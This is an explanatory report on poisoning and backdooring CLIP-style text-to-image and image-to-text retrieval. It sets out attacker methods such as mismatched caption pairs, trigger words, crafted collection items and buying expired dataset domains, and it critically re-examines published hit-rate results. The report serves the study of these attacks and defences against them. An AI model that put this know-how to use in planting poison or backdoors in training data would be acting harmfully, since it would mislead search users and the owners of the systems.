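# Cross-modal poisoning of text-to-image and image-to-text retrieval

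## How does an image-text search work, and where can it be poisoned?

An image-text search engine finds pictures from a written description, or written descriptions from a picture. This is called cross-modal search because the query is in one kind of data, or modality, and the results are in the other. Modern engines do this without tags or keywords, using neural networks that turn each picture or sentence into a list of numbers. The engine returns the items whose numbers are closest to those of the query. The networks learn from pairs of images and captions, often scraped from the web with no human review. In cross-modal poisoning, an attacker exploits this by planting mismatched pairs, such as photographs of aeroplanes with captions about sheep. A model trained on the poisoned data then shows aeroplanes to people who search for sheep. Other searches keep working, so the engine's owner has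 little reason to look for a fault.

### Ranking by similarity

Image-text search usually uses a dual encoder, which has one network for images and another for text. Both networks turn their inputs into vectors of the same length in a shared embedding space, so a program can compare a picture with a sentence directly. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

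The comparison itself is a piece of school geometry. The cosine similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A common version of CLIP produces 512 numbers for each input, but this example uses two for simplicity. The caption "a lamb on the grass" becomes (0.8, 0.6), and the searched collection (the stored items that a query is ranked against) holds three photographs: a sheep at (0.6, 0.8), a dog at (0, 1) and an aeroplane at (0.8, −0.6). All four vectors have length 1, so the inner product of any two equals the cosine of the angle between them. The caption's inner product with the sheep is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, with the dog 0.60 and with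 the aeroplane 0.28. The engine sorts the photographs by these numbers and shows the sheep first.

Only the order of the similarities matters. Real similarities are much lower than in this toy case. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) measured correctly matched pairs with a pre-trained CLIP model and found values centred on about 0.25. A target item (whatever the attacker wants returned) can therefore have a low similarity to the query, as long as it scores higher than the other items in the collection.

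Which other items those are depends on the direction of the search. Add a second caption, "two sheep in a field", at (0.6, 0.8), and the similarities form a small table:

| | Sheep photo | Dog photo | Aeroplane photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a lamb on the grass" | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| "two sheep in a field" | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Text-to-image retrieval ranks the images in a caption's row, and image-to-text retrieval ranks the captions in an image's column. The 0.28 in the top right corner is the lowest score in the lamb caption's row, so the aeroplane photo ranks last for that caption. It is also the highest score in the aeroplane photo's column, where the only other caption scores zero, so the lamb caption ranks first for that photo. An attack can therefore succeed in one direction and fail in the other, even though both use the same similarities.

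### How training places the vectors

Before training, the two encoders have no reason to put a sheep near the word "sheep". The contrastive loss supplies one. CLIP's version, in the form that Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, write out in full, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right]$$

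Here *N* is the number of image-text pairs in a batch, the small portion of the data that the model processes in one step. *I<sub>j</sub>* is the vector of the *j*-th image and *T<sub>j</sub>* is the vector of the caption listed with it, both scaled to length 1. The index *k* runs over the same batch. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the cosine similarity for vectors of length 1. The temperature τ is a positive number that the model learns along with its other parameters, and the logarithm is natural.

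Each fraction is a share between 0 and 1. The first sum trains the model to match each image to its own caption among the *N* captions in the batch, and the second trains it to match each caption to its own image. The loss gives these two directions of retrieval equal weight. If all similarities were equal, each share would be 1/*N* and the loss would be log *N*, or about 4.85 for a batch of 128. Lowering the temperature τ increases the share of the item with the highest similarity. For the lamb caption and the three photographs above, the sheep's share is 0.45 at τ = 1 and 0.97 at τ = 0.1.

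The loss formula contains no term for whether a caption is true. An image and a text count as matched if the dataset lists them together. If the dataset pairs an image of an aeroplane with a sentence about lambs, the loss falls as their vectors move closer, just as it would for a correct pair. Training can bring the vectors together by changing either encoder or both.

### Three points of attack

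Mismatched training pairs can poison a search even when nobody has touched the collection and the user types an ordinary query. In the toy example, suppose training on poisoned pairs changes the lamb caption's vector from (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0). The sheep photo then scores 0.60 and the aeroplane photo 0.80, so the aeroplane comes first.

Yang and colleagues assume a fairly weak attacker who can get a small number of pairs into the training data, for instance by posting them on social media where a crawler will pick them up. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or training settings and can't control the training. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same assumptions. They specify between 1 and 10,000 poisoned samples and add that the attacker can't be sure the dataset's builders will collect any of them.

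Buying expired domains is a more dependable way to poison a dataset than posting material online and hoping the dataset includes it. Large image-text datasets often consist of web addresses with captions, and whoever trains a model downloads the images later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how an attacker can buy expired domains that such a dataset still links to. The attacker can then change the images at those addresses, while the captions in the dataset stay the same.

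The retrieval experiments are more modest in scale than poisoning the open web. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the already trained CLIP model, meaning that they trained it further, for ten passes over a poisoned dataset of roughly 160,000 pairs. Training CLIP from scratch on poisoned data would have taken enormous computing power. Fine-tuning is common practice, so the threat is real, but an attacker would have to tamper with the smaller dataset used for it.

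An attacker can poison training pairs with a trigger, which is a word, phrase or image pattern that activates the attack when it appears in a query. The attacker adds the trigger to some training inputs and pairs them with the content they want returned. After training, the search returns that content when a query contains the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. This attack, called a backdoor, is harder to notice than redirecting every search about sheep, but it works only if somebody submits a query that contains the trigger.

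Assumptions about the attacker vary much more in this work. In *BadCM*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) assume a dishonest data supplier, or someone who publishes poisoned material online, who can change training examples but not the training process. They plant triggers in either modality, so that a doctored image retrieves chosen texts or a doctored sentence retrieves chosen images. Their attacker needs no access to the victim's model and uses a separate, publicly trained one to decide which image regions and words should hide the trigger. Yao and colleagues also test trigger words and trigger sentences, under the same weak assumptions as for their mismatched pairs. At the other extreme, *BadCLIP++* (2026) gives the attacker complete control of the training, because the attacker publishes the model that victims download. Results obtained with that much control are weak evidence of what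 an outsider with a few hundred web pages could do.

**Crafted items in the searched collection.** The attacker leaves the encoders unchanged and adds an item whose vector lies close to the expected queries. In the toy example, an image at (0.8, 0.6) would score 1.00 for the lamb caption and displace the sheep, regardless of what the image looked like to a person. Papers often call this "data poisoning" too, which is easy to confuse with the training attacks, so this report uses the term "collection poisoning" instead.

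Attackers can poison an image search engine because it keeps indexing new pictures from crawlers and advertisers, as Hu, Chen and Li (2022) point out in *Towards Making a Trojan-horse Attack on Text-to-Image Retrieval*. They put altered QR codes on advertising images so that the advertisements would appear for any query containing a particular word. Attackers can also add poisoned text to a collection. The attack in *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) adds one crafted caption for each query and leaves the pictures unchanged.

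An attacker who poisons the collection needs no access to the training data, but usually has to know much more about the model. The basic method requires the encoders themselves, because it adjusts an image's pixels step by step until the image's vector moves where the attacker wants it. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, justify assuming this access by arguing that many systems run on public models such as CLIP. They also consider two attackers who lack it, neither of whom needs to know what else the collection holds. One crafts the image on a substitute model and hopes that it works on the real one. The other sends the real system up to 100,000 queries and uses the returned scores to adjust the image.

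In *Poison once, fool many* (December 2025), Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues criticised earlier attacks for assuming that the attacker knows the exact query in advance. Their attacker knows the concept being searched for but not the phrasing, knows the model and the similarity function, and can alter a small part of the image collection. One variant weakens the attacker further by having the search engine rank images with a different similarity score from the one the attacker planned for.

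### Measuring a redirected search

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned pairs divided by the total number of training pairs. Yang and colleagues planted 125 pairs among about 161,500, a rate of about 0.08%. They added their pairs to the clean data, whereas the *BadCM* experiments converted existing examples into poisoned ones, so the same rate can also mean fewer clean examples.

Hit@K is the share of queries for which at least one target item appears in the first K results. For example, if the highest-ranked aeroplane appears at ranks 1, 3, 4, 12 and 30 for five queries about sheep, then three of the five queries return an aeroplane in the first five results, so Hit@5 = 3/5 = 0.6.

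A Hit@K score means little without the clean model's score for comparison, because when the target class is large, some of its items get hits by chance. When Yang and colleagues ran randomly chosen captions through a clean model, one particular aeroplane photo appeared in the first ten results for 3.2% of the captions, and at least one aeroplane photo appeared there for 20%.

MinRank is the rank of the highest-ranked target item, averaged over the queries, so a lower value means a stronger attack. For the same five queries, it is (1 + 3 + 4 + 12 + 30) / 5 = 10. A single query whose best target ranks far down the list can raise the average a lot, which is why papers report MinRank together with Hit@K.

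Yang and colleagues' tables apparently count first place as 0, so their MinRank values need 1 added to give the usual rank. For sheep captions redirected to aeroplane photos, they report a Hit@1 of 0.280, a Hit@5 of 0.864, a Hit@10 of 0.936 and a MinRank of 2.192. Those hit rates mean that the best aeroplane photo ranks first for 28% of queries, second at best for another 58.4%, sixth at best for 7.2% and eleventh at best for the remaining 6.4%. If first place counted as 1, the average would be at least 2.58, which is higher than the reported MinRank. A MinRank of 2.192 therefore puts the best aeroplane photo, on average, just below third place.

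### From misclassified pictures to redirected searches

The research began with classification. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tried to make a CLIP-style model give one chosen photograph a specific wrong label. They paired the photograph with captions describing the wrong class, added these pairs to a dataset of 3 million and trained a model from scratch. With three poisoned pairs, the model gave the intended wrong label, out of 1,000 possible labels, in about 40% of trials. They also tested a backdoor, a small checkerboard patch meant to make the model give the chosen label to any image containing it. The backdoor needed 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, to succeed about half the time.

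CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with one short caption per class ("a photo of a basketball") and picking the nearest. A classifier of this sort is therefore an image-to-text search over a tiny collection, which suggests that attacks on it could extend to real search engines. Carlini and Terzis mention that they also managed to attack the text encoder, but they concentrated on images because most earlier work had. Yang and colleagues then studied searches that rank whole collections of images against a written query, and asked whether text was as vulnerable to poisoning as images.

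A backdoor that works in image classification may not work in image-text retrieval. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, rebuilt several published backdoors in CLIP and tested each poisoned model on tasks other than the one its designers had used. Three of them, including Carlini and Terzis's, had success rates near 1.0 in image classification but 0.0001 in image-text retrieval. The main tests used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in only ten classes, and all three attacks corrupted the image encoder, so the result does not rule out backdoors designed for search.

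## How do mismatched pairs make a search return the attacker's images?

Yang and colleagues tried three versions of the attack with mismatched pairs. The first pairs many captions about sheep with one photograph of an aeroplane, so that a search for sheep returns that photograph. The second pairs the sheep captions with photographs from the whole aeroplane class, and succeeds if the search returns any aeroplane. The third redirects two classes in this way at once, for example sheep to aeroplanes and sofas to birds.

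The second version requires the model to learn more than the first, where it only has to learn where one photograph belongs. In the class attack, both the test captions and the aeroplane photographs in the searched collection are new to the model, so it must have learned a general link between sheep captions and aeroplanes. The attack doesn't use a trigger word either. One of the test queries, "Two lambs, one white and one black, graze on grass", doesn't contain the word "sheep".

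### The datasets and the poison

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the version of CLIP that uses the ViT-B/32 image encoder, which splits each picture into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and processes them as a sequence. They made ten passes through the poisoned data in batches of 128 pairs.

They did this on two datasets. Flickr-PASCAL combines about 159,000 unlabelled image-caption pairs from the photo site Flickr with half of PASCAL. PASCAL has 1,000 photographs in 20 classes, with five captions per photograph. Its other half is the test set, with 25 photographs per class, so the sheep attack is tested with 125 captions on a collection of 500 photographs. COCO has about 617,000 pairs. Its test set has 3,900 photographs, 50 from each of 78 classes, and the queries are 250 captions of photographs labelled "boat", which the attack redirects to photographs of dogs.

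COCO photographs often show several objects, and Yang and colleagues labelled each photograph with just one of them, chosen at random. A photograph labelled "dog" may therefore also show a boat, and a "boat" caption may hardly be about boats, either of which would make the results harder to interpret.

The poison consisted of 125 pairs on Flickr-PASCAL and 1,420 pairs on COCO, where the poisoning rate was about 0.24%. The training half of PASCAL has 25 sheep photographs with five captions each, which is also 125 pairs. Every labelled sheep caption therefore appears to have been used twice in training, once with its own photograph and once with a photograph of an aeroplane. The poison would then be about half of the labelled sheep pairs, although it was only 0.08% of the whole dataset. The Flickr part presumably adds some genuine sheep pairs, but nobody has counted them because they are unlabelled.

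### What a poisoned pair does during training

On Flickr-PASCAL, only about one batch in ten contains any poison. The contrastive loss makes up for some of this rarity by reacting most strongly to pairs that the model currently gets wrong. Take the half of the loss that matches a caption to its image. Let *s* be the similarity of the listed pair and *p* the share that the listed image gets among all the images in the batch. Apart from a constant factor, the loss changes with *s* at the rate

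$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s}=-\frac{1-p}{\tau}$$

When *p* is close to 1, the model already matches the pair well, so training barely moves it. When *p* is close to 0, training pulls the pair together almost as strongly as it can.

In the toy example from the previous section, at a temperature of 0.1, the sheep photograph has a share of 0.97 for the lamb caption, so this correct pair pulls with a strength proportional to 0.03. The aeroplane photograph has a share of about 0.001. If the dataset lists the aeroplane as the match, the pull is proportional to 0.999, about 36 times as strong. The gap shrinks as the model learns the false pair.

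Meanwhile the correct pairs pull back. Suppose the same caption appears once with a sheep and once with an aeroplane, and both photographs compete in the same batch. The two losses add up to

$$-\log p_{\text{sheep}}-\log p_{\text{aeroplane}}$$

Since the shares can't add up to more than 1, the sum is lowest when each is one half. Real batches are more complicated, but the calculation suggests that training on both kinds of pair will raise aeroplanes to the level of sheep and won't train the model to push sheep out of the results.

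### The results on both datasets

The table gives the scores Yang and colleagues report, with the clean model's scores on random captions in brackets as a baseline. A MinRank of 0 again means first place.

| Attack | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep → one aeroplane photo (Flickr-PASCAL) | 0.320 (0.000) | 0.928 (0.032) | 0.968 (0.032) | 2.2 (79.2) |
| Boat → one dog photo (COCO) | 0.016 (0.000) | 0.472 (0.020) | 0.784 (0.036) | 12.7 (153.9) |
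| Sheep → aeroplane class (Flickr-PASCAL) | 0.280 (0.024) | 0.864 (0.088) | 0.936 (0.200) | 2.2 (51.0) |
| Boat → dog class (COCO) | 0.012 (0.024) | 0.212 (0.072) | 0.516 (0.116) | 15.3 (123.1) |
| Two at once: sheep → aeroplane (Flickr-PASCAL) | 0.352 (0.048) | 0.864 (0.120) | 0.976 (0.216) | 2.2 (46.6) |
| Two at once: sofa → bird (Flickr-PASCAL) | 0.008 (0.048) | 0.248 (0.152) | 0.552 (0.208) | 12.8 (33.9) |
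| Two at once: boat → dog (COCO) | 0.016 (0.020) | 0.272 (0.060) | 0.604 (0.120) | 13.9 (125.4) |
| Two at once: zebra → train (COCO) | 0.012 (0.012) | 0.180 (0.020) | 0.516 (0.032) | 12.8 (288.5) |

The single-image attack put one particular aeroplane photograph, out of a collection of 500, in the top five results for 116 of the 125 sheep captions. Of these attacks, it is the most useful to someone who wants to promote an advertisement or smear a person.

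Its baseline ranks of 79 and 154 are odd, though. For any caption, a photograph picked at random should rank near the middle of the list on average, around 250 of 500 or 1,950 of 3,900. Perhaps the chosen photographs happened to lie close to most captions, or perhaps the ranking ran over a smaller collection than the paper describes. The jump in the hit rates is much too large for this discrepancy to explain, but the improvement in rank is hard to interpret.

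Adding a second redirection did little to weaken the first. With both in place, sheep searches returned aeroplanes about as often as before, and boat searches returned dogs slightly more often. Each redirection had its own poison, so the total poisoning rate doubled to 0.16% on Flickr-PASCAL and roughly doubled to 0.52% on COCO.

On COCO, the class attack puts a dog first for only 3 of 250 boat captions (Hit@1 of 0.012), though about half the captions return a dog in the first ten results. Part of the contrast with Flickr-PASCAL comes from the size of the collection, since 50 boat photographs compete for the top places on COCO, against 25 sheep photographs on Flickr-PASCAL. Relative to the whole collection, place 16 of 3,900 is higher than place 3 of 500, but that helps the attacker little if users only look at the first few results.

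Results also vary between runs and with the training data. Yang and colleagues repeated the sheep-to-aeroplane class attack five times and got an average Hit@10 of 0.958 and an average MinRank of 2.4, both close to the figures in the table. Hit@1 averaged only 0.208, with a standard deviation of 0.065, so the 0.280 in the table came from one of the better runs. On COCO, training with one caption per image instead of five raised Hit@10 for the class attack from 0.516 to 0.712.

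Other changes mattered less. The attack reached roughly the same MinRank on two more CLIP models, one with about three times as many parameters, and it already worked after one or two passes over the data. Longer queries weakened the single-image attack a little. When Yang and colleagues lengthened the sheep captions from about 9 words to about 27 by repeating them, Hit@5 fell from 0.920 to 0.856. Repeating a sentence is a poor imitation of a long, detailed query, so this test is weak evidence of how people who write such queries would fare.

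Another group reported much higher hit rates on COCO in *Semantic Shield* (2024), a paper mainly about defences. They paired boat captions with dog images at the same poisoning rate of 0.24%. Without a defence, Hit@1 was 18%, Hit@5 was 57.2% and Hit@10 was 82%. Their image encoder had learned from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and they trained the model for 30 passes instead of fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP for ten. CLIP's original training on 400 million pairs may make it harder to mislead, but the gap could also come from a difference in the tests. The paper describes the goal as returning dog images for boat captions, then says that the tests used 100 poisoned images, which suggests that images were the queries. With two redirections at once, Hit@1 for the same pair of classes jumped to 77%, which *Semantic Shield* does not explain. The results support the claim that the attack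 works on a different model, but the gap in hit rates is weak evidence that CLIP is harder to mislead.

### A fairer baseline

Random captions are an odd baseline for sheep captions because about one in twenty of them is about aeroplanes, and an aeroplane image is the correct result for those. A better baseline is how often a search for sheep would return an aeroplane without the poisoning.

Yang and colleagues report something close to this in a different experiment, where they kept both encoders frozen. This model is the original CLIP before fine-tuning, and they tested it on the sheep and boat captions themselves.

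| Class attack | Random captions, clean model | Sheep or boat captions, untuned model | Sheep or boat captions, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr-PASCAL, Hit@1 | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.280 |
| Flickr-PASCAL, Hit@10 | 0.200 | 0.032 | 0.936 |
| Flickr-PASCAL, MinRank | 51.0 | 47.9 | 2.2 |
| COCO, Hit@1 | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| COCO, Hit@10 | 0.116 | 0.140 | 0.516 |
| COCO, MinRank | 123.1 | 126.7 | 15.3 |

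On Flickr-PASCAL, the fairer comparison makes the attack look stronger. Only 4 of the 125 sheep captions had an aeroplane in the first ten results before poisoning, and 117 did afterwards. On COCO, Hit@1 for boat captions rose from 1 caption in 250 to 3, although the main results make it look as if poisoning lowered Hit@1 from 0.024 to 0.012. A difference of two captions is too small to support a conclusion.

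The untuned model isn't a perfect baseline, because fine-tuning on clean data could also shift the rankings. The best comparison would be a model fine-tuned on the clean dataset and tested on sheep captions, which the paper doesn't include. The untuned model's MinRank also varied across five runs, averaging 83.6 with a standard deviation of 20.2, and the paper doesn't explain why. A frozen model gives the same results on the same data, so something else must have changed between runs, probably the split of PASCAL into training and test photographs. If so, the 47.9 in the table depends considerably on which photographs were in the collection. Neither problem threatens the main finding, since even 47.9 is far above 2.2.

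### Are the sheep still there?

A bigger problem is that neither Hit@K nor MinRank measures how many of the attacker's images a search returns. In the class attack, 25 of the 500 photographs in the collection are aeroplanes, and one of them in the top K results is enough for a hit. A page with nine sheep and one aeroplane gets the same Hit@10 as a page with ten aeroplanes. MinRank depends only on the position of the highest-ranked aeroplane.

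The reported numbers suggest that the results page mixes aeroplanes with other photographs. In 72% of the sheep searches, the first result is not an aeroplane. On average, about two photographs, probably of sheep, rank above the highest-ranked aeroplane. Yang and colleagues don't report how many aeroplanes appear in the first ten results or where the correct sheep photograph ranks.

Their test of ordinary searches measured how often a caption's own photograph appeared in the first ten results, averaged over the test captions of all classes. After the class attack on Flickr-PASCAL, the share was 0.968, so the photograph was missing for about 80 of the roughly 2,500 test captions. Even if all 80 were sheep captions, searches with the other 45 sheep captions still returned the correct photograph. An aeroplane appeared in the first ten results for 117 of the 125 sheep captions, so at most eight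 of those 45 searches lacked one. By this rough calculation, at least 37 searches returned both the correct sheep and an aeroplane.

The true number is probably far higher. The clean model missed about 73 captions, and there is no reason to think most of them were about sheep. The calculation assumes that the test ranked every caption against all 500 photographs. It can't be repeated for COCO because the ordinary misses there far outnumber the 250 boat captions.

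The attack puts aeroplane images near the top of the results for the average sheep search, but much of the rest of the page may be fine, so "redirected" slightly overstates the effect. One inserted image is enough for an attacker who wants to expose people to a hateful picture, but these experiments provide little evidence that the attack can hide every picture of sheep.

### Ordinary searches

The attacks barely affected searches for other things. On Flickr-PASCAL, the clean model returned the correct photograph in the first ten results for 97.1% of captions. After the three attacks, the figure was 97.3%, 96.8% and 95.4%. When a photograph was the query and the search returned captions, the clean model scored 98.4% and the poisoned models scored 98.0%, 98.0% and 95.8%. The attack that made two redirections at once did the most damage, but it failed on only about 13 more of the 500 photographs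 than the clean model.

On COCO, the poisoned models did better than the clean one by two to three percentage points in both retrieval directions. This is probably due to differences between training runs rather than the poison, and differences that large could also hide a loss of the same size. *Semantic Shield* also found no large loss on COCO. Its clean model returned the correct image in the first ten results for 75.1% of captions, compared with 74.7% after either the single or the double redirection.

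An average over all classes can hide side effects in a few of them. Captions about sheep, cows and horses each make up only a twentieth of the Flickr-PASCAL test set. If the poison had also moved captions about a few other farm animals closer to aeroplane images, the overall score would hardly have changed. Yang and colleagues give no scores for separate classes, so the engine's owner has good reason to ask about concepts similar to the poisoned one before accepting that everything else still works.

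### Are sheep and aeroplanes an easy case?

To check whether their example was special, Yang and colleagues ran the class attack on all combinations of the 20 PASCAL classes. In most cases the average MinRank was around 10. That is still a large effect, but sheep to aeroplanes, at 2.2, is one of the easier redirections. Sofas to birds, at 12.8, is closer to typical, and the first result in that attack is almost never a bird.

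The attack worked worst when it redirected searches to pictures of people. Yang and colleagues found people in training photographs throughout the other classes. A photograph labelled "chair" shows a group of people sitting together, and one labelled "tvmonitor" shows a man with his laptop. The captions often describe the people and leave out the labelled object. These pairs teach the model that pictures of people go with sentences about people, so the same number of poisoned pairs must counteract more correct ones.

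That explanation makes sense, but the scoring may also be partly responsible. The test collection presumably also contains photographs of people sitting on chairs that are labelled "chair". If a sheep search returns one of these, the attacker has got a picture of a person, but it counts as a miss because of its label. It also pushes photographs labelled "person" further down the list. The paper doesn't separate the two effects, but a recount with every visible person labelled would.

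Later work tries to improve the attacker's choice of classes. *MP-Nav* (Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that pairing concepts at random often gives a weak attack, which can fail altogether when many harmless pairs dilute the poison. Its method looks for concepts that are similar in meaning and poisons robust examples of them, and the paper reports that this makes the class attack significantly more effective. The drawback for the attacker is a less dramatic result, since a search for sheep might return goats rather than aeroplanes.

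Sheep and aeroplanes fit this rule badly, because they have little in common but are among the easier pairs. A possible but untested explanation is that the photographs have more in common than the words. One of the aeroplane captions describes a fighter jet parked on grass, and many sheep stand on grass under an open sky.

### Poison from a different dataset

So far the poisoned training data and the searched collection came from the same source. An attacker who posts material on the web cannot count on this, so Yang and colleagues also poisoned one dataset and ran the searches on another. They used about 540,000 image-text pairs from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with short descriptions of the regions in each picture. Visual Genome has no class labels, so they treated any image with a description containing "sheep", "lamb" or "goat" as a sheep image, and any with "plane" or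 "jet" as an aeroplane image.

They fine-tuned CLIP on the poisoned Visual Genome data and then searched the Flickr-PASCAL test photographs with the usual sheep captions. An aeroplane came first for 36% of the captions, and appeared in the first five results for 88% and in the first ten for 96%. MinRank was 1.98. With the baseline, an aeroplane appeared in the first ten for 23.2% of the captions, and MinRank was 35.1. The attack's scores are slightly better than those of the original attack, but Hit@1 varied so much between runs that it is safer to treat the two as about the same.

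The attack worked even though the crude keyword search must have mislabelled some pictures, which makes the result more worrying. An attacker apparently doesn't need carefully labelled material, or any knowledge of the photographs that the engine will later search. However, the test covers only one pair of classes, and both datasets consist of everyday photographs with plain English descriptions. Yang and colleagues limit their claim to datasets with a similar distribution. The experiment doesn't show whether poisoning with everyday photographs would redirect searches in a medical archive or a shop's catalogue.

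## How few poisoned pairs change the results?

The sheep attack used 125 poisoned pairs, or 0.08% of Flickr-PASCAL, and the boat attack used 1,420, or 0.24% of COCO. Yang and colleagues tried several poisoning rates on each dataset and found that more poison made the attack stronger. On Flickr-PASCAL, though, about 50 pairs (ten photographs with five captions each), or 0.03%, already gave a MinRank of about 6. This means the highest-ranked aeroplane photograph came seventh on average, compared with about third at 0.08%.

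One or two passes over the data were also enough for the attack to work, so stopping training early would not have protected the search engine. Later passes made the results fluctuate but did not permanently weaken the attack. The model trains on each poisoned pair once per pass, so it learned to link sheep captions with aeroplanes from 125 to 250 examples scattered among 160,000 to 320,000 others.

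### The share of sheep captions

The poisoning rate compares the poison with the whole dataset, but most of the dataset has nothing to do with sheep. The poison looks much larger next to the genuine sheep pairs. If *m* is the number of mismatched pairs for a concept and *g* the number of genuine ones, the poison's share of the concept is

$$\frac{m}{m+g}$$

If only PASCAL's labelled sheep pairs count, *g* is 125 and the 125 poisoned pairs have a share of one half. At the lower rate of 0.03%, the poisoned share is still about 29%.

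The unlabelled Flickr captions lower these figures by an unknown amount. If one Flickr caption in a thousand is about sheep, there are about 159 more genuine pairs, and the 125 poisoned pairs fall from 50% to 31% of all pairs with sheep captions. If it is one in a hundred, they fall to 7%, which is still nearly 90 times the overall poisoning rate of 0.08%.

There is a reason to think that this share matters more than the share of the dataset. The previous section considered a caption that appears once with a sheep and once with an aeroplane. Suppose instead that it appears *g* times with the sheep and *m* times with the aeroplane, and that both photographs always compete in the same batch. If *q* is the share that the model gives each photograph, the losses add up to

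$$-g\log q_{\text{sheep}}-m\log q_{\text{aeroplane}}$$

When the two shares add up to 1, this sum is lowest at *q*<sub>aeroplane</sub> = *m*/(*m* + *g*), the poison's share of the concept. Adding ten million pairs about motorbikes would not change *m* or *g*.

The same calculation suggests why a modest share is enough to put an aeroplane near the top of the results. At a share of 29%, the aeroplane scores lower than the sheep, but it only has to outscore photographs of dogs, sofas and trains, which hardly anybody pairs with captions about sheep.

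Real training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and the motorbike pairs also adjust the encoders that handle sheep. The importance of concept share is therefore an inference from the loss function. Yang and colleagues didn't test it, but they similarly attribute the weak attacks on pictures of people to the many unlabelled people in the data, which lower the effective poisoning rate.

The COCO results fit the inference loosely. The attack was weaker on COCO than on Flickr-PASCAL, even though the poisoning rate was three times as high. An average COCO class has about 1,500 training photographs, or roughly 7,600 captions. If boats were an average class, 1,420 poisoned pairs would be about 16% of the boat pairs, compared with up to 50% for sheep. The share would be higher if boats are rarer than average, which they may well be, because people appear in so many COCO photographs. COCO's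 larger collection also explains part of the gap.

Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of dataset size. They cut COCO's training data to a half and then a quarter, keeping the same fraction of every class, and held the poisoning rate at 0.24%, so the number of poisoned pairs fell from 1,420 to about 710 and then 355. The searches still ran on the same 3,900 photographs. The attack's strength showed no consistent relation to dataset size, so within this range the number of poisoned pairs seems to matter little.

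That test can't separate the two kinds of share, because removing boats and everything else in proportion keeps both constant. A better test would fix the dataset size and the number of poisoned pairs, and vary only the number of genuine boat captions.

### Counting the flowers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*, but on composed image retrieval, where the query is a picture plus a sentence saying how the result should differ from it. Their trigger was the ordinary word "flower", and their target was a picture of Hello Kitty. They fine-tuned CLIP on CIRR, a dataset with 28,225 training examples, 116 of which contain "flower".

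They poisoned the data in four ways. The table gives the share of training examples containing "flower" that were poisoned, and how often Hello Kitty appeared in the first five results for queries containing the word.

| Method | Poisoned examples | Clean "flower" examples left | Poison's share of "flower" | Hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the target of every "flower" example | 116 | 0 | 100% | 99.5% |
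| Change the target of some of them | 70 | 46 | 60% | 73.5% |
| Add copies of other examples with "flower" written in | 70 | 116 | 38% | 56.6% |
| Add examples with sentences written by ChatGPT | 70 | 116 | 38% | 2.3% |

The second and third rows both have 70 poisoned examples and a poisoning rate of about 0.25%, but the attack is weaker where more clean examples of the word remain. A clean model never ranked Hello Kitty in the first five results.

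The fourth row is a reason not to read too much into this. It has the same number and share of poisoned examples as the third row, but the attack almost completely fails. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the poisoned examples. Perhaps the model learned to recognise ChatGPT's sentence style instead of the word "flower". The examples in the third row are also less natural than those in the second, so part of the drop from 73.5% to 56.6% may not be due to share.

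Two other comparisons avoid this problem because they use only changed targets. When the trigger was "purple", Zhang and colleagues changed 127 of the 212 examples containing it, again 60%. This attack was about as successful as the one with 70 "flower" examples, although it used nearly twice as many.

They also attacked FashionIQ, a dataset of clothing pictures, with the trigger "red". The word is so common there that poisoning 60% of the examples containing it meant poisoning 919 out of 18,000, a rate of 5.1%. This was about twenty times the rate on CIRR, but the attack was weaker. The target appeared in the first 50 results for 69% of the queries, compared with 95% on CIRR. The datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to one cause, but the higher poisoning rate clearly didn't make up for using a common word as the trigger.

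These experiments support the idea that an attacker competes mainly with the clean examples of a concept. But they used single words and queries that include a picture, so they don't establish this for captions about sheep. *Nightshade* (2023) makes the same argument for models that generate images from text. An attacker on those models has to offset only the clean examples of one concept and closely related concepts, which are a tiny part of the training set.

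### Training from scratch on a million pairs

In the attacks described so far, the victim was a pre-trained CLIP model. Yao and colleagues instead trained CLIP from scratch, using a million pairs from each of two web datasets, Conceptual Captions (CC3M) and YFCC, whose Flickr data is noisier.

Their first attack paired one photograph with captions about the wrong class. Success levelled off at 35 poisoned captions per photograph, or 0.0035% of the data. At that point the CC3M model gave the wrong label to 23 of 24 attacked photographs. The test measured classification, not the photograph's rank in a search. The total amount of poison may also have been larger, because if all 24 photographs went into the same training run, they added 840 poisoned pairs, or about 0.08% of the data.

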